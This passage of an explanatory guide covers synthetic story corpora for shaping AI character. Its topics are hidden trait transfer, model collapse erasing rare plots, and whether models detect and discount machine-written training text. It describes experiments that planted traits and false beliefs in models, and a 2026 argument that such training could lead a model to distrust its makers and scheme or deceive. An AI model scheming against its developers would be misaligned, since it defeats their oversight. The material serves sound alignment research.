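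The method assumes that the trait transfers consistently and isn't needed for the tasks. It also always finds some shared change, even when there is no hidden trait. If every dataset consisted of stories about integrity, the shared change might be the intended lesson. A builder should therefore include other writing by the same generator, such as maths solutions and code.

### Training a student as a probe

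Before training the successor on the stories, a builder can train a student model on them and test it for unwanted traits. The best student for this test is a copy of the successor's own base model, because even a smaller model from the same family starts with different parameters. When students learned from teachers' probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but acquired little from any of them. A small student could therefore fail to acquire a trait that the successor would.

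The probe should use the planned training method, because LoRA and full training can give different results. Tests should cover related traits and measure the probability of each answer, since a trait can grow for some time before it shows in ordinary replies. Even then, finding a trait tells the builder more than finding none. To learn whether the probe can detect anything, the builder can plant a harmless trait:

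1. The generator writes 10,000 stories with an added instruction to love owls, and another 10,000 from the same prompts without it.
2. A filter removes every story that mentions birds or anything closely associated with owls, and the builder keeps equal numbers from both sets.
3. The builder trains several copies of the successor's base model on each set and gives them all the same assistant training.
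4. The builder compares how likely the two groups are to name owls and related animals as favourites.

If the students trained on the owl-loving generator's stories prefer owls, other traits could pass through the same pipeline. If they don't, the builder should test several more traits before trusting the result, because the paraphrasing experiment showed a clear effect for dolphins but not for owls. Repeating the test with a generator from a different model family would show how much switching families reduces the transfer of traits through stories.

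## Loss of rare plots over successive generations

Each corpus contains only the plots that its generator happened to write. If a model trained on that corpus writes the next one, it starts from that narrower set. After several rounds, uncommon plots may be gone even though every remaining story is good. Researchers call this model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

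### How a plot disappears

A rare plot can disappear by chance alone. Suppose the harbourmaster refuses to believe the AI's confession in one of every 40,000 stories. A corpus of 40,000 randomly sampled stories would contain one such story on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/40,000)^40,000, or about 37%. A successor that learned its plots only from a corpus without this plot would never write it, and neither would any model trained only on the successor's stories.

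The risk grows with each round. This table shows the case where every model writes 40,000 stories and exactly reproduces the plot shares of its training corpus.

| Expected copies in the first corpus | Gone from the first corpus | Gone by the fifth | Gone by the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically never | Practically never | Practically never |

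*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives a similar result for words: the time a chain of models takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

A plot can also disappear because the generator favours typical stories. Preference training has this effect, as explained earlier, and so does sampling at a low temperature. If three plots have shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, and each generation raises every share to the power 1.5 and rescales them to total 100%, the rarest plot falls to about 1.5% after one generation and 0.2% after two.

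| Generation | Commonest plot | Second plot | Rarest plot | Copies of the rarest in 12,000 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% | 600 |
| 1 | 81.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 186 |
| 2 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.24% | 29 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.013% | 1 or 2 |

Sharpening nearly removes a plot with 600 copies in three rounds, which chance alone would almost never do. Writing more stories protects against chance losses but not against sharpening, which would produce the same shares in a corpus a hundred times larger.

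A cautious judge adds to the sharpening. In the earlier screening example, one round of judging lowered the share of morally hard stories among the good ones from 10% to 6.2%. If each successor writes hard stories at the rate they appear in its training data, and the same judge screens its output, the share falls to 3.8% in the second generation and 2.3% in the third.

### The first demonstration and the reply

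Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They finetuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each 64-token block of text with 64 tokens of its own, and trained the next model on those continuations. Later generations predicted the original articles less well. The decline was minor when they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round.

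Researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original text, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less. In their experiments, later models increasingly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but accumulated errors also led them to write some text that the first model would never have produced. A count of unusual stories could therefore stay high while the original rare plots disappear.

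The experiment combined both causes of loss. The samples were finite, and the models generated text with beam search, which keeps only the few most likely continuations at each step and so favours typical text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old text whenever they train a new model. They tested whether this matters using *TinyStories*, the children's stories that Eldan and Li generated. In each round, they trained a new small model from scratch and had it write as many stories as the original collection contained. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other, they were added to the collection.

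When new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. By the eighth round, one wrote of "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones, the models' predictions stayed as good or improved. The larger amount of text didn't explain this, because replacing the old stories with a new set as large as the accumulated one still made the models worse, though more slowly.

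A model that fits a straight line shows why accumulation helps. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data in generation *i* and adds only 1/*i*² as much error. The total error is therefore the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64 however many generations there are.

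That limit applies to average error, which can stay low even when rare cases disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the models trained on accumulating data still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories. Unusual dilemmas could disappear from a story corpus in the same way.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

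Part of the disagreement was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in average error to a complete loss of variety, so two teams could look at the same graph and disagree about whether the model had collapsed.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely for models pretrained on the web, because developers keep human text and improve their filters. In the simplest model of the process, the number of generations before total collapse grows with the dataset's size and variety, so web-scale training could continue for trillions of generations. They expect some rare data to disappear, but don't know how much or how quickly. As far as they knew, nobody had worked out whether keeping old data while adding new data, which limits average error, also protects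 rare data.

Other papers also give reasons to worry about average performance. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. Both results are consistent with the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved, because error can stop growing and still be higher than with human text alone.

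In September 2026, Liu and Han's *Break Step* traced some of the fastest collapses to a programming mistake involving the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws (unrelated to the seeds in a story prompt). When vLLM, a popular program for running models, receives one random seed for a whole batch, it uses the same draws for every request. If the builder reuses that seed in the next generation, the same draws favour the same words again, and training strengthens those words each time.

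Liu and Han ran three generations of one small model and measured the share of distinct four-word runs.

| How the program set the random seed | Share of distinct runs after three generations |
|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, the same every generation | 0.15 |
| One seed for all requests, changed every generation | 0.95 |
| A separate seed for each request | 0.999 |

The mistake probably doesn't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, because they used beam search, which normally involves no random draws. Correcting it also doesn't prevent every kind of decline. With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent while their scores for distinct wording stayed high. But the correction takes one line of code, so it is worth making before attributing repetition to a deeper cause.

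### Models retelling stories

In a related group of experiments, which involve no training, researchers have had models pass texts from one to the next, as in a game of telephone. A builder creates such a chain by giving the generator old stories to rework, or by rewriting the same story many times.

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) passed a story through 50 copies of a model. The story stayed the same for long stretches between bursts of revision. From the 14th retelling to the 41st, the versions stayed close in meaning. The word "magic" survived almost the whole chain, but "learn" disappeared after the first few versions. The paper presents this single chain as a preliminary result.

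*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 20 human texts, six assistant models and 50 steps per chain. The models rephrased the text they received, continued it, or wrote a new one inspired by it. After each step, the researchers measured length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

They looked for attractors, values towards which chains move wherever they start. To find one, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial value. If the line is final = 0.1 + 0.2 × initial, texts that start at 0 and 1 end at 0.1 and 0.3, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Attractors were stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so a builder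 can't judge the effect of many rewrites by checking the first.

Instructions in the prompt can account for much of what a chain preserves. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) passed ten stories through 15 model agents and judged the agents relatively more accurate than people, though they tended to lengthen the stories, whereas people shorten them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that the prompt had told the agents to be as accurate as possible. It reran the test without that instruction and concluded that the reported accuracy came from the prompt.

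Readers may not notice what repeated AI retelling removes from a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions produced by 100 successive AI retellings. The retold versions seemed more polished and credible, but they conveyed facts less well, included fewer perspectives and had less emotional force. A judge model that rewards polish could therefore prefer the stories that have lost the most.

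These chains show the direction in which a model changes a text, but not what a successor would learn from the results. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that variety between sentences could even increase when a fixed model repeatedly rewrites them.

### Training chains on stories and other text

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) tested fiction directly, along with news summaries and scientific abstracts. Each of its six rounds finetuned a new copy of OPT-350M. The first copy was trained on human text, and each later copy only on text generated by the one before it. Variety of wording, meaning and sentence structure fell throughout, most of all in the tasks that left the most room for creativity. The study did not compare plots, and a model as small as OPT-350M writes far worse fiction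 than current generators do.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, later tested how much synthetic text a chain can include before its output degrades. They ran chains of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, adding new human text in every round. On one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. They fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and the decline levelled off when about half the batch was synthetic.

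The result depended heavily on the kind of text. One Reddit collection lost much of its quality and variety, while another and a set of senators' tweets lost little. Across 800 smaller collections, those with more varied wording tended to deteriorate more, and those of higher quality deteriorated less. Collections with more varied meaning also tended to lose less quality. These are correlations in short posts, but they give a builder another reason to vary a story's events before its vocabulary.

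Kovač and colleagues also trained models on text from several domains at once. A model's output in one domain depended mostly on the human text from that domain. Even a large amount of human writing from other domains may therefore do little to preserve a particular kind of fiction.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, by a different team (Guo and colleagues), found that grammatical forms disappeared in a regular order over ten-generation chains. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and constructions that depend on a sentence's social context disappeared before those that depend only on its structure. If plots behave the same way, a plain confession would outlast one that depends on who in the harbour already knows what.

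### Why a story corpus is a special case

In the *TinyStories* experiment, the models were trained only on stories, so collapse ruined their English. A corpus about AI characters is a tiny part of a successor's training data. Anthropic's later set of 30 million tokens would be 0.006% of a 500-billion-token pretraining run. The successor learns grammar and storytelling from the rest of the data, so it would probably still write fluently after its range of AI characters had narrowed.

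Ordinary tests would miss this loss. If stories of this kind were 0.006% of the test text and the model's penalty on them rose by 1.0 per token, which would be a serious decline, the average penalty would rise by only 0.00006. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where models trained on synthetic text kept their fluency better than their factual accuracy.

A developer that keeps trillions of tokens of human text but replaces 12,000 old stories with 12,000 new ones is accumulating text overall. But it is replacing nearly all of its stories in which an AI acts with integrity, because people have written few of them. If influence stays within a domain, as Kovač and colleagues found, this replacement matters more than the overall accumulation.

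The plots most likely to be lost are often the ones that made the corpus worth building. A successor's training data will include many stories in which an AI returns a lost wallet or admits a small mistake, but perhaps only a few in which an AI reports another AI's misconduct, or confesses even though this makes things worse for the clerk who covered for it. Once such a plot is lost, the successor has to rely on what it learned from other data, and much human fiction about AI under pressure ends in betrayal.

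The loss may also be smaller than the tables suggest. A program chooses the situations and seeds, so a generator can narrow only what the prompt leaves open. A successor also starts from broad pretraining and can write plots that its story corpus didn't contain. None of the experiments described here followed AI characters through several generations of training, so the speed of the loss is unknown.

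### Keeping the rare plots

The simplest precaution is to keep every earlier corpus, along with any stories written by people. In the sharpening example, suppose each generation trains on the original stories and all later sets, and every set is the same size. After three rounds, the rarest plot makes up 2.0% of the combined corpus, compared with 0.013% if each new set replaced the last. Its share still falls, because each new set contains fewer stories with that plot. Reserving a fixed 20% of every corpus for the original stories stops the fall at about 1.1%.

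Old stories may contain faults that the builder has since learned to recognise, so they should go through the current screen. A person should read any rare stories it rejects.

Quotas work more directly. If the grid requires 600 stories with the rarest plot, each generation gets 600, however rarely the generator would produce that plot unprompted. The prompt has to specify the plot, because at a share of 0.24%, it would take about 250,000 drafts to get 600 such stories by chance. But a quota protects only plots that somebody has listed, and the generator can fill it with 600 versions of the same scene, so each quota also needs to be checked for repetition.

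Selection by an outside verifier has some experimental support. In some of its chains, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* kept the 70% of passages in each generation that a larger model scored highest. The scores measured whether a reader could answer questions about a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Selecting by score maintained the systematic link between the form of sentences and their meaning, while keeping a random 70% did not.

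That filter preserved clear communication, which is different from preserving rare plots. A verifier can't restore a dilemma that is missing from every draft, and it may reject an unusual story as a mistake. It is most useful for checking that a story contains the plot required by its quota.

To see whether the generator is producing a narrower range of plots, a builder needs to test it without quotas or detailed seeds, which would hide the change. Each generation can write stories from the same few loose prompts, such as a request for a story about an AI that makes a mistake at work, and the same judge labels the plots every time. If a plot makes up 0.24% of the generator's stories, a sample of about 1,250 has a 95% chance of including it at least once.

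The builder can also estimate the sharpening from the counts. For each generation, the builder divides the share of a common plot by the share of a rare one and takes the logarithm of the ratio, then divides the newer generation's logarithm by the older one's. In the example, log(81.1/1.55) ÷ log(70/5) recovers the power of 1.5. With 1,250 stories from each generation, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 1.7, which is narrow enough to show that the rare plot is becoming rarer while the generator still writes it.

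## Whether models recognise machine-written stories and discount them

The dangers discussed so far come from a successor learning the wrong things from its stories. A successor might also notice that a machine wrote them and learn less as a result, or later distrust the developer who used them. These problems need not occur together, since a model could recognise every synthetic story and still learn from it, just as people learn from novels they know are invented.

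### Whether models can tell

Most researchers have tested the narrower ability of a model to recognise its own writing. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten leading models write "security questions" meant to reveal which model was answering. They found no consistent self-recognition. Given several answers, the models tended to pick the one they considered best, regardless of which model wrote it.

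*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text, which could have come from any of ten models. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. They rarely claimed a text as their own, and they were less accurate on longer texts. When asked which of the ten models wrote a text, they did little better than chance.

A model may be able to detect more than its answers show, though. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured output entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Assistant models had lower entropy after their own text than after text by other models, even when every model wrote and read in the character of a pirate or a scientist. Authorship can therefore affect a model's predictions even if the model can't name the author.

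Successors usually train on stories before they become assistants, so base models' ability to recognise AI writing matters more here than assistants' ability. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that the base version of a small Llama model could barely tell its own text, or the assistant version's, from human writing. The assistant version did better, and it correctly predicted that its own texts would be longer than human ones, while the base model predicted the opposite. The paper proposes that a model needs earlier exposure to its own kind of text to recognise it. Newer base models have probably trained on far more AI writing, so they may do better.

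The closest evidence on training documents comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach models false facts. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, to rate how machine-written a sample of these documents looked. On most topics, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as high as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. An editing pass meant to remove obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders, made the documents look more synthetic to Claude Sonnet 4.

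Builders should therefore assume that a capable assistant can identify their stories as synthetic if asked. Removing stock names and phrases makes a corpus more varied, but it may not hide that a model wrote the stories.

### Whether models learn less from a source they distrust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed that ordinary training can lead a model to rely more on reliable sources. They mainly used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people.

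1. They gave people random strings as aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.
2. They wrote definitions that linked each alias to a name. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings.
3. They trained the model on these definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. The answers agreed with the definitions that had one tag (xyz was a queen) and contradicted those that had the other.
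4. They then trained it on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, and tested it on questions about those aliases.

The model did better on new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, although nothing in the last round of training rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small but held up over 20 repeats. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked even better than those with the reliable tag, which remains unexplained.

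The style of machine-written text could act as a tag in the same way. But the model in this experiment learned to discount a source because other training text contradicted it. A successor might therefore learn to discount a developer's synthetic stories if the developer's synthetic textbooks and news reports are full of mistakes, and to trust the stories if those texts are accurate. This is a guess, because the experiment used toy data and no fiction.

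### What happened when the documents looked false

Slocum and colleagues tested this with training data closer to a story corpus. They chose 24 false facts, from invented but believable news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

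The models generally used the more plausible facts in practical tasks and defended them through four rounds of argument with Claude. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The researchers also changed the documents, or what the model knew about them, to see what would weaken the beliefs.

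| Change | Effect on belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Naming real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none | No difference |
| Replacing technical language with everyday language | Somewhat weaker on some tests |
| Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the method | None |
| Opening each document with a warning that it was synthetic and false | Weaker only for facts that contradict basic knowledge |
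| Using chats that told the model to pretend the fact was true | The model didn't believe the fact once the instruction was gone |

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings also failed to keep a much larger model from believing false claims. The model was trained on documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, and repeatedly called them false. Training raised the average rate of belief in such claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Yet models recognised the claims as false when given the same documents in the prompt.

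Models take account of sources when they read documents in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information and found that the models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Asking a model whether it trusts a story is therefore a poor way to predict what it would learn from training on that story.

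These results make a large discount unlikely in current models, but they don't rule one out for story corpora. The researchers, most of whom used LoRA, taught isolated facts to existing assistants, whereas a story corpus is meant to shape a character, often before the assistant exists.

Slocum and colleagues also used less text, at about 20 million tokens per fact. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens, some 550 times as many.

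That gap is smaller than it looks when measured per dilemma. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about aligned AI used about half of the 11 billion tokens, spread over 2,671 dilemmas, or roughly 2 million tokens per dilemma. But all the documents support the same general picture of AI, and a model may detect billions of tokens of invented support more easily than a few million. On the other hand, synthetic text made up only about 1% of their training mix, compared with half of the documents in the false-fact experiments.

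### The argument that stories could breed distrust

In June 2026, a post called *Alignment pretraining could backfire* described a worse outcome than a discount. Its author argues as follows:

1. The documents about good AI are invented, and nothing else in the training text refers to them. People discuss a popular novel in reviews and essays, but nobody has ever discussed the harbour story.
2. A model that knows enough about its own situation will notice this, along with the sheer quantity of such text.
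3. Its character then has to fit what it has noticed, which is that its makers distrusted it and interfered with its picture of the world.
4. Fiction offers a ready-made character of this kind, the child who discovers that its parents lied about the world outside, breaks free and turns against them. *The Matrix* has a similar plot.
5. A model that identified with this character would be prone to scheming and deception.

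The author calls this speculative, but worries that the method could work well on moderately capable models and then fail in more capable ones, in ways that are hard to notice. Distrust learned this early might also survive later training, as the good effects of such documents seem to. The author would rather use honest training data, such as Claude's constitution, which sets out principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

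Commenters replied that no experiment supports the prediction. One argued that a model that starts with good expectations has less reason to resent its earlier training than a neutral model has to resent its later training. The same commenter cited the finding that a document's apparent source hardly affects what a model learns from it. The author answered that those experiments were far smaller, and that bigger models with a more consistent picture of the world might come to treat stories about good AI as Llama treated the false law of gravity.

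Another commenter doubted that a model could understand its situation during pretraining or midtraining, or recall the documents in detail afterwards. The author agreed that a base model has no settled character that could feel deceived, but added that it might store real and invented text differently. The assistant that emerges later could then use that difference to reason about how it was made.

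Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, to tell them apart. The probe identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false facts.

Developers also use synthetic text for many other purposes, such as teaching a model about machine learning research, so a model may have no reason to single out the stories. It also has no natural training set to compare with its own, since cost and availability shape every corpus. The author answers that text about good AI is meant to change a model's beliefs about the world, while text meant to teach skills leaves those beliefs alone.

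The weakest part of the argument seems to be the claim that a model will resent the stories if it notices they are machine-written. Human writing also includes many people who learn that adults made up their bedtime stories and don't resent it. Which reaction a model imitates may depend on whether anyone tried to hide the truth. But a scheming model would try to pass its builder's tests, so easy precautions make sense even without evidence of resentment.

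### Why a story is not a false report

Unlike an invented news report, a story isn't presented as a record of real events, and readers of the harbour story aren't meant to conclude that the two boats exist. The story's form already makes clear that it is invented, so a model that detects this gains no new information.

Fiction can still mislead in other ways. Twelve thousand stories about honest AI may suggest that writers usually portray AI as honest. Crediting a story to an invented author makes a false claim about the real world, and a story that names Claude could be mistaken for a record of something Claude did.

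Models might also learn less from obvious fiction. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that told the assistant to pretend, the model seems to have learned the false fact as part of a role and dropped it afterwards. A successor trained on stories could likewise learn how AI characters behave without changing its own conduct. But stories don't tell the assistant to pretend, and when the same instruction appeared at the top of a document, it weakened belief without always preventing it.

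Anthropic's results also suggest that stories don't have to seem factual to improve a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues describe the company's first stories as "clearly fictional", and training on them still reduced misconduct.

Anthropic's general documents, by contrast, are meant to look like real pretraining text. They must not include dates, authors' names or links, partly because such details would be visibly fabricated and could contradict other text. A document may start without a title or introduction, as if it were part of something longer, and it may be written as a blog post from Anthropic.

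Leaving out these details reduces the number of false statements, but it also removes clues to where a document came from. A transcript of a podcast that never took place is still a false report, even without a date. The distrust argument therefore applies more strongly to these documents than to the stories. However, Anthropic has published its prompts, so later models may learn about the practice from their training data.

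### Telling the model what the stories are for

The post's author and both critics support telling the model why the documents exist. A builder could label each story or add separate documents that explain the whole corpus. A label for the harbour story might read: "A language model wrote this story to show how an AI can be honest about its own mistake."

The experiments with warnings suggest that a truthful label wouldn't stop a model from learning. A different risk is that the model ties the good conduct to the label. Slocum and colleagues deliberately created this kind of link by putting a short marker before every document and not training the model to predict the marker. The model then brought up the false fact from the documents less often in unrelated conversations, though it still believed the fact.

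That helps with a stray fact, but a builder wants honesty to appear everywhere. It may be safer to label only some of the stories and explain the rest in separate documents. Tests of conduct should never include the label. A label saying that real AI systems don't behave this way would also undermine the story.

### An experiment with three kinds of attribution

A builder can measure both the discount and the distrust by training matched models on the same 12,000 stories with different openings.

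| Version | What comes before the harbour story |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled | Nothing |
| Labelled | A sentence saying that a language model wrote it, and why |
| Attributed to people | The name of an invented human author |

A fourth model trains on ordinary text instead of stories. The training program should skip the opening lines when it calculates the loss, so that the models trained on stories all learn from the same words. The false attributions are themselves deceptive, so the builder should use them only in research models that nobody will deploy.

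After identical assistant training, the builder tests each model's conduct twice, once without mentioning the stories and once after giving a true account of who wrote them and why. The scenarios should include chances to mislead the developer, because a model that distrusts its developer might not admit this when asked. The builder should also ask each model who wrote a sample of the stories, since the model may not have believed the human names.

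Here are some invented misalignment rates:

| Training text | Nothing said about the stories | After the true account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 40% | 40% |
| Unlabelled stories | 20% | 22% |
| Labelled stories | 25% | 25% |
| Stories attributed to people | 20% | 31% |

In this example, the unlabelled stories produce a gain of 20 points and the labelled ones a gain of 15, a discount of a quarter. The true account removes more than half of the gain from the falsely attributed stories but none of the gain from the labelled ones. That would be evidence for the distrust argument and a reason to label the stories despite the smaller gain.

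The experiment needs about 1,100 separate scenarios per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%. It needs more than 25,000 to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 21%, so it can rule out a large discount but not a small one.

The builder should repeat the experiment at several model sizes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger models distinguished more between sources, while Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. If the true account does more damage in larger models, developers should start labelling their stories before they train the next generation of models on them.
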